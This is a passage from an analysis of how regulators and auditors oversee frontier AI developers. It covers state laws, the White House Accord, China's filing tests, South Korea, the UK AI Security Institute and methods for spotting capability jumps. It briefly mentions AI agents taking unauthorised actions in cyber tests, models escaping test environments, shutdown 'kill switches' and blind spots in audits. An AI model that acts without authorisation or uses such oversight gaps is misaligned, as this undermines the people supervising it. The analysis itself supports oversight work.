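New York differs from California mainly in how it supervises companies. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. They need the office's agreement to send summaries of internal risk less often than every three months. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

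A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, main owners and contacts, not particular models or training runs. Unlike the EU's notification duty, it therefore does not alert officials to a large new run.

The office can make further rules, including reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could perhaps ask developers to report their training compute, or results from tests during training, without new legislation. Its power to require an outside audit is more doubtful, because the examples in the text all concern information. The amended act has no audit clause, although the December 2025 version required an annual audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal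 Preemption Debate* (2025).

### Illinois and the annual audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to commission an annual independent audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, calls this a significant new obligation with no equivalent in California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers don't have to publish a framework or commission an audit until a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

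The act otherwise follows the same pattern, requiring a transparency report, summaries of internal risk and incident reports within 72 hours. It adds that the risk summaries in the transparency report must be machine-readable so that others can more easily verify claims about a model.

Section 10 of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* contains the audit provisions. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result.

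The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can restrict note-taking and copying, impose confidentiality and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The act does not mention model weights, checkpoints, training logs or a right to run new tests, but an auditor could argue that some of these are necessary. For example, if the company promised in its framework to run a hacking test each time training compute doubled, the auditor would struggle to verify this without compute logs and dated test results. The auditor would have a weaker claim to such records if the framework were vaguer.

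The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with Section 10, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods, the information the auditor reviewed and any conflicts of interest. Readers can see what kind of evidence supports the auditor's conclusion, unless the company has redacted that part.

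Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and may make the same redactions if officials ask for access to it. It must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but the act gives neither the attorney general nor the agency an express right to see that copy. By contrast, the AI Office in Brussels can demand the documents a provider keeps.

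The Illinois audit checks compliance annually and need not take place before a model's release. A company could release a much stronger model in February and have its next audit in December. The auditor also measures the company against the company's own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The auditor could still find failures that could otherwise easily stay hidden, such as a dangerous-capability test that the company promised but did not run, or a transparency report that misdescribes the results.

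Incident reporting is in Section 15, which the audit does not directly cover. The auditor would look at how the company handles incidents only because the framework has to describe it.

### California's rules for auditors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating the auditors, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026.

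Under California's AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit in the state from 1 January 2029 without registering with the Government Operations Agency. According to a law-firm summary on the legal news site Mondaq, a covered audit is one that assesses the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the audited company with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Their reports must include results, supporting documentation and the limitations of the audit, and auditors must keep the files for at least ten years.

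California's SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors. Those who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks can become Independent Verification Organizations, which must report regularly on their methods, governance and funding. Developers may have a reason to hire one, because if someone sues over harm caused by a model, having had an audit under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The state must also let companies reuse work done for similar requirements, so an Illinois audit might meet part of California's standard, although someone would have to check it for gaps.

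The weakness of this arrangement is that auditors have little compulsory work, since SB 53 does not require an audit. But if California later requires audits, it will already have a register of auditors and rules on their independence. Virginia is considering something similar. It has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws.

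Newsom then issued Executive Order N-9-26 on 18 September. It brought forward some of the deadlines, so the state must publish its criteria for the voluntary credential by 1 May 2027 and open the register during that year. According to the Mondaq summary, the order also gave the Government Operations Agency until 16 November 2026 to consult national experts and advise the governor's office on how feasible and effective four measures would be:

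- placing Independent Verification Organizations on site at frontier AI companies;
- having them check the frameworks, release reports and risk assessments that the companies write;
- a "kill switch" for shutting down a frontier model, which the government would verify;
- making companies report more incidents in which they lose control of a model.

The order asked for advice on these measures but did not adopt them. On-site auditors would probably do the most to reveal a capability jump, because they could see test results during training instead of reading a summary at release. Independent verification of the documents would add an outside check that SB 53 lacks, and wider incident reporting would cover some of the escapes that fall outside the law's current definition of an incident.

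### The White House Accord

At the federal level, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long. The companies commit themselves to four layers of control, according to a commentary in the National Law Review:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The accord names cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models gaining access to systems in unintended ways.
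2. An internal team checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outsiders, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The accord goes further than the state laws on timing because it expressly includes monitoring during training. The state laws require companies to describe how they review risk before release or extensive internal use, so a company could comply without testing a model partway through training. To check the first layer properly, an auditor would have to ask when the company measured a model's abilities and whether its methods could have detected a sharp improvement.

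But nobody can enforce the accord. Although Trump called it "morally binding", it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. It does not say who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must examine or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. A company could hire a sympathetic consultant for a week and claim to have honored its commitment. The text suggests that turning the four steps into law over time may make sense.

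### Federal testing and the FRONTIER Act

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests some models before release. Its tests are evaluations, not audits, and they remain voluntary, so a company could decline to submit even an alarming new model. Jonathan Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists the accord and a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations among the voluntary safeguards that the Trump administration has favored. Several bipartisan bills would require some checks, including evaluations before deployment, independent audits, incident reports and ways to shut down dangerous systems. None had become law when Tam reviewed them after the accord.

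The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives (H.R. 9925), would require the largest AI companies to submit their language models to independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. On 15 September 2026, CBS reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had expressed support for parts of the bill, including the audit requirement. It was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

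How much a federal audit would reveal depends on what the auditor must examine. An audit of the model could uncover a dangerous ability that the company had missed. If the auditor only checked the company's procedures, as in Illinois, that ability could go unnoticed as long as the company had followed its policy. The auditor's rights of access and the timing of the audit would matter at least as much as the word "independent" in the bill.

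### Could federal policy override the state laws?

Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself; that would normally take an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court judgment. New York finished its amendments after the order, and Illinois passed its audit requirement despite strong opposition from the administration.

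The state laws already allow federal rules to replace some or all of their requirements. California and New York can let a company meet an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if that standard requires comparable incident reports and independent audits. The White House Accord is very unlikely to qualify, because it is voluntary and sets no deadlines for reporting incidents. A federal law with a strong audit requirement could replace the Illinois audit without much loss. If Congress instead barred states from regulating frontier models without replacing their laws, the country would lose its only mandatory audit of frontier developers, possibly before the first audit had taken place.

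### Instruments in force, dated and proposed

| Instrument | Status | Applies to | Main documents and their readers | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013, California | In force since 1 January 2026; appeal pending in late November 2026 | Developers of generative AI publicly available to Californians | Training-data description: public | No |
| SB 53, California | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers; most duties only for large ones | Framework and release report: public. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries: state | No |
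| RAISE Act, New York | From 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus a company disclosure statement to the state | No |
| SB 315, Illinois | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | As in California | As in New York, plus an audit report: public and state, both redacted | Yes, every year |
| SB 813, California | Signed September 2026; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | Auditors who want a state credential | Annual report on methods and funding: state | Does not require developers to have one |
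| AB 1405, California | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Auditors of compliance with state law | Registration details: state | Does not require developers to have one |
| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Six signatory companies | Internal and external audit reports: board committee | Promised, but not enforceable |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Proposed | The largest AI companies | Depends on the final text | Would be compulsory |

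## Requirements in China, South Korea and the United Kingdom

China requires a company to file a public chatbot with the internet regulator before release, and officials can try it out before they accept the filing, whereas California lets a company publish its report and release its model on the same day. South Korea's statute is closer to the American ones. The United Kingdom has no such statute, but a government institute tests many of the leading models by agreement with their developers.

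### How filing works in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, issued in July 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this generally covers public chatbots and image generators. A company whose app only calls an already filed model needs just a lighter registration with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the CAC's 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

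*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, written by the pseudonymous Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes China's process for reviewing models before release. It is based on interviews in 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The company submits a security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also creates accounts that let provincial officials test the model. If the officials are unhappy with the model's answers, the company fine-tunes it and tries again, sometimes several times.

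Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang writes that many companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan says regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. The interviews support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. But the lawyers' accounts sometimes conflicted, and the procedure kept changing. Because the CAC publishes only successful filings, outsiders cannot tell how many models it delays.

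### Checking the training data

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what a company should check. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and succeeds TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the full text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The standard is only a recommendation, but *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's guide to the 2024 draft, suggested it might become binding in practice because companies submit documents based on it when they file. Companies can hire a firm to run the checks, but according to industry insiders almost all ran them themselves.

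The check of the data has five steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, the company takes a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting, it samples the data from each source again. If more than 5% is prohibited content, it may not train on data from that source.
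3. It keeps proof of where the data came from: a licence for an open dataset, a contract for purchased data, a collection record for scraped data and the user's authorisation for customers' inputs.
4. It filters all the data, using methods such as keyword lists, classifiers (models that sort content into categories) and spot checks by people.
5. It tests the quality of the result. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data (text, images, audio or video), and at least 96% must be free of prohibited content. Software screens at least 10% of all the data of each type, and at least 98% must pass.

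The assessor also samples at least 10% of the records for the two rounds of source checks, the open datasets and the purchases, and the collection records for at least 1,000 scraped items. The assessor then checks another 100 scraped items for anything that the owner had expressly barred others from collecting, for example in a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that web crawlers should not visit. A single missing record in these samples is enough to fail.

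A hand check of 4,000 items gives a fairly accurate estimate of how common prohibited content is. At the pass mark, 160 of the items (4%) are bad, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. The check is much worse at finding rare content. If one document in 100,000 explained how to make a pathogen more dangerous, the sample would have about a 4% chance of including at least one (1 − (1 − 0.00001)^4,000). The software screens far more documents, but it detects only what its keywords and classifiers cover, and a few such documents would hardly change the pass rate.

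### What the standard prohibits

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medicine and do not count when the company checks a data source.

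The standard places the most emphasis on political content. A company's keyword list must contain at least 10,000 terms, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The standard does not require keywords for the other categories.

The rules on data rights are strict. The company must put someone in charge of intellectual property and open a channel for complaints. It must also check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items for personal information, and have the person's consent or another legal basis for each item that contains it. But several Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on data sources and intellectual property are hard to enforce, and that a company could hide data that broke them. CSET also doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so hard and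 updating their models so quickly.

### Testing the model's answers

For the output test, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates them at least monthly. People judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 of these questions, and software judges its answers to a sample at least as large. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable in each check. The test uses the model's raw output, before the finished product's filters are applied, so filtering cannot help a model pass.

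In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of legitimate questions, on subjects such as Chinese history, beliefs and ethnic groups. Provincial offices often expect better results than the standard requires, according to the technology company NetEase. It recommends preparing 5,000 to 10,000 questions and aiming for a refusal rate of 97%, but it sells compliance services and so has an interest in making the process sound demanding.

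### Would filing reveal a dangerous new ability?

A much more capable model could pass these tests without the change being detected, because the score is only the share of acceptable answers. A model that had become far better at breaking into computer networks would get the same score as its predecessor if it still handled political questions correctly. The list of 31 risks does not explicitly include hacking or weapons. A question about explosives might fit under the promotion of violence, but it would test only whether the model answers, not whether its instructions would work. The standard also does not require the model's training compute to be reported.

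The company must repeat the assessment after an "important" update, but the standard does not define "important". Comparing the old and new results could show whether the model had become more or less compliant, but would reveal little about its abilities.

The earlier document, TC260-003, translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), told providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons. It did not explain how, and the 2025 standard omits the passage.

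Officials with a test account could look for such abilities themselves. The CAC does not disclose what it tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be central to the tests. The standard also covers only services to the public, so a company could use a new model internally for months before an official tested it.

In September 2025, two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China published a non-binding framework that covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction (Sheehan and Singer, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025). China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

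On 16 October 2026, two ministries proposed export controls with criteria tied much more closely to capability. A company would need a licence to export a model that has at least two trillion parameters, was trained with at least 10^26 FLOP or ranks in the top ten on a leaderboard, according to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. The draft would ban exports of AI that is highly successful at escaping test environments or copying itself, unless it is already public. Companies must already register such exports while the ministries finish the rules, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). None of these requirements would apply to a model offered only inside China.

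### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has three parts, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*: transparency for generative AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields. The safety requirements are in Article 32 and the high-impact rules in Articles 33 to 35, and a system can fall under both, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes.

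A draft notice from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT generally sets the compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as in the American state laws, although compute is not the only criterion. Developers of qualifying systems must take safety measures throughout the system's lifecycle and submit the results, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. Officials therefore receive information about the most heavily trained models, but the developers produce it.

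South Korea's penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000). IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* lists three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to tell people that they are dealing with AI, failing to appoint a required representative in Korea, and disobeying an order to stop or correct a violation. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, adds refusing an inspection. Neither lists skipping a safety assessment. The ministry could apparently fine a company for that only if it discovered the omission, ordered the company to correct it, and the company ignored the order.

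The ministry has also suspended most enforcement for at least a year. It will generally defer fines and fact-finding investigations during that time, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life or human-rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. The pause in investigations probably matters more than the pause in fines, which are small, because officials will have little opportunity to check whether a developer's safety results are accurate.

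Critics see this as deliberate. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". That description goes a little too far, since the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). Developers have had to comply since January, even if the ministry is unlikely to check for now.

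### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute after hosting an international summit in 2023, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that a public body should do this work mainly because developers' own safety research followed no common standard and because only governments can run national security tests that depend on very sensitive knowledge. The institute now has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year.

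OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give the institute access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to an August 2026 news report by Sandle. Some of this access exceeds what customers get. According to the lawyer Whittaker in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that they had worked with the institute and its American counterpart to test and strengthen their safeguards, and the British government described "deep system access" provided by developers. The depth of access depends on what each company agrees to.

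The institute publishes some of its findings, including a Frontier AI Trends Report. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that in the summer of 2026 the institute described unauthorised actions by AI agents during 122 runs of its cyber tests. But no statute requires it to publish a result for every model, or to name the models it requested but did not receive.

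The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot make a company hand over a model. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given AISI the pre-release access it requested to their latest models. AISI can download the parameters of open-weight models without the developer's cooperation, but only after they are made public.

The institute also has no power to stop a release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it found harm. The research group praised the institute's technical capacity but argued that the institute's findings were not connected to regulatory action.

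The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but said the government would consider mandatory tests if the existing arrangements failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. The government has also promised to establish the institute in law, but it could do so without obliging any company to cooperate with the institute. The science minister, Patrick Vallance, told lawmakers that testing might remain voluntary, MLex reported.

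### What officials can see before release

Chinese officials can read a company's self-assessment, blocked keywords and test questions, and can question the model through a test account until they are satisfied. Korean officials depend on the safety results that developers of very large models submit, and generally will not investigate during the grace period. British testers can measure a model's hacking ability directly, sometimes with deeper access than customers get, but they need the company's agreement to test before release. British officials are therefore the most likely to discover a jump in dangerous capability, but they cannot block the release. Chinese officials can keep the service offline, but their tests seem to concentrate on prohibited content.

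## Detecting a capability jump from the records of training runs

A high test score does not by itself mean that a model has made a capability jump. New models usually beat old ones, so an investigator first needs a forecast of what the next model would probably score. Someone with a company's training records can make and check such a forecast in five steps:

1. Record the same things for every training run: the training compute, the data, each later stage of training, and the scores of dated checkpoints on a fixed set of tests. The tools and the number of attempts should stay the same.
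2. Fit a trend to the earlier models, for example a line through the record scores over time, or through scores against compute.
3. Extend the trend to the new model and put an interval around it, such as the range where nine out of ten new models should fall. The interval has to allow for errors in the trend and for the ordinary scatter of models around it.
4. Compare the new model's score with the interval. The forecast should be in writing before anyone sees the score, because it is easy to find a curve that fits afterwards.
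5. If the score is well above the interval, find out why. Give the old model the new model's tools and settings and test it again, check for contamination, then test checkpoints from before and after each stage of training.

Retesting the old model should come first because it takes little work. If its score rises as much as the new model's did, the test setup has changed, and the new model may be no more capable than the old one. If the gain instead appears between the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, the investigator knows to examine the reinforcement learning stage.

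### Effective compute

Training compute is a natural thing to plot scores against, but developers also learn to get more out of each operation. Effective compute takes account of both:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a reference model

Suppose a company trains a new model with four times the compute of its last one. Better methods and data would also now let it match the old model with a third of the compute. The new model's effective compute is therefore 4 × 3 = 12 times the old model's. A regulator who knew only about the fourfold increase would expect too little of the new model and might mistake an ordinary result for a jump.

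Training compute comes from logs, but the efficiency gain is an estimate, and often a poor one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, a researcher needs models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three such families, all from Meta's Llama series. If b rises by Δb in a year, efficiency grows by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Their averages, k = 0.168 and Δb = 0.297, give a factor of about six a year, but the results from the three families ranged from 1 to 50.

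That range is too wide to be very useful. If a company's training compute quadrupled over a year, its effective compute would have risen 24-fold on the central estimate, and anywhere from 4-fold to 200-fold across the full range. The company can make a much better estimate by training small models with its old and new methods and comparing them directly. Records of those experiments would greatly help an investigator.

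### Putting different tests on one scale

A long trend also needs a measure that lasts. Most benchmarks are useful only for a while: early models all score near zero, and a year or two later the best models all score near the maximum. Three of the paper's five authors work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and two at Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They dealt with the problem by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale:

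score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. The slope α is high when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to passing most of them over a small range of capability.

The team fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing the scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The best models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

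Ho and colleagues then tested whether the scale could be used to detect a sudden acceleration. They generated artificial scores in which the rate of progress doubled at some point, fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint, and flagged an acceleration if the later line was steep enough compared with the earlier one. With moderate noise in the scores, they detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection take about four times as long.

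The method also raises many false alarms. In artificial data with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. If a real acceleration happened in 20 out of 100 periods and the method caught every one, it would also raise about 30 false alarms in the other 80, so most alarms would be wrong. The paper sensibly treats an alarm as a reason to investigate and not as a finding.

On real scores, the best breakpoint was in April 2024, when the rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is a factor of 1.95, just under the twofold threshold the team had set, so the method would not have raised an alarm. The change was probably real, since Epoch AI later found an acceleration on three out of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. Developers train these models, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering.

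### GPT-6 Astra on two measures

Epoch keeps a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses larger units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and progress up to then had been roughly 15 points a year. At that rate, the forecast for September 2026 was 150 + 15 × 1.07, or about 166. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch put it at 167.

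A more careful forecast leads to the same conclusion. Using data from before Astra, Epoch AI fitted a line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that had set a record on release, and found a rise of 14 points a year. The line is at 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8 for a new record-setting model. Epoch calculated the interval by refitting the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adding the usual scatter around the line. Astra scored 1.7 points above the line, or about six weeks ahead of the trend. That is well within the interval, so there was no capability jump on this measure.

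A model would have had to score 5.5 points above the line, equal to almost five months of normal progress, to fall outside that interval. The index is fairly imprecise, so a smaller jump would look like ordinary scatter.

The picture is very different on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games from the organisation ARC Prize. A model has to explore each game and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with human players, who can solve all the games. On ARC Prize's Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and decides, among other things, what the model can remember between moves.) These are the scores of five models on both measures:

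| Model | Released | Epoch Capabilities Index | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 158.7 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 62.7% |

Both results can be true, partly because of the S-shaped curve in Ho and colleagues' formula. When a benchmark is far too hard for a model, the model can improve for months and still score close to zero. Once its capability gets close to the benchmark's difficulty, the same steady improvement raises the score quickly.

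In a rough calculation, a curve of that shape drawn through Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol predicts an ARC-AGI-3 score of 38% for a model exactly on Epoch's trend line in early September. A curve through Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 predicts 84%. Astra's 62.7% falls between the two. The formula fits the ARC-AGI-3 score only loosely because the score isn't a simple share of correct answers, and a range of 38% to 84% is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. Still, the rise was already under way by late July. Astra's score would have astonished someone who had only the spring's scores, but it should have been much less surprising to someone who had followed the summer's models.

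The index also averages over many kinds of test. If a model became much better at exploring unfamiliar environments and improved normally at everything else, its index score would hardly move. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the model as "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", which may be fair for this particular ability. The average could hide a large improvement in hacking in the same way, so regulators cannot substitute a general index for tests of dangerous abilities.

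The choice of harness also makes scores harder to compare. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% with this harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that much of the press compared this score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

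The older model had done much better with similar help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims to have reached 99.95% with Opus 5 and its own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product and needs an independent check. If it holds up, a model from July could already do what seemed new in September, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence of a jump in the model itself. The Standard harness comparison is better evidence because all the models were tested under the same conditions.

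### Anthropic's test for a twofold acceleration

A jump is an unexpectedly large gain in one model, but progress can also speed up across a series of models without any one of them standing out. If Epoch's index began to rise by 28 points a year instead of 14, new models would take nearly five months to reach 5.5 points above the old trend.

Anthropic has a threshold for such a jump in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments. The version in effect since July 2026 has two conditions, according to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect that overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that the cause is the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

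METR, an outside group, has now applied this kind of test with access to Anthropic's records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it worked with company data, including information on training, compute and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, METR found that scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (figures quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's report as saying that the company had made as much benchmark progress in a year "as they did between October 2023 and October 2025".

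The records were most useful for finding the cause. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster than before, which ruled out the obvious explanation for the acceleration. It estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but described that number as very uncertain. An outsider with only benchmark scores could have measured some of the acceleration but could not have ruled out faster compute growth as the cause.

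METR itself gave most of the good reasons for caution about the headline figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. For overall progress on well-defined tasks, METR gave a wider range than for the index, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The policy also calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which may not be the rate in the period METR used.

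Staff surveys were much less informative. In informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive, but Infobae reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence. A person can finish each task much faster without the whole company speeding up as much, because other work becomes the bottleneck. METR (2026) had raised a similar complaint in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that a survey with a small sample and coarse questions provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

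The measurement cannot settle whether Anthropic crossed its threshold of two, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, concluded from the report on 6 November that the company had already crossed it. In its share prospectus, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently" do so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company amended the prospectus on 10 November to say that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what it had observed in current models. The day before the amendment, it had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold.

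The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. They also show a limitation of checking models one at a time. An auditor who assessed only Mythos 5.2 could have agreed with everything in its system card and still missed the trend, which is the more important finding.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Readers can't repeat the analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended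 the redactions, arguing that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

### How often to test

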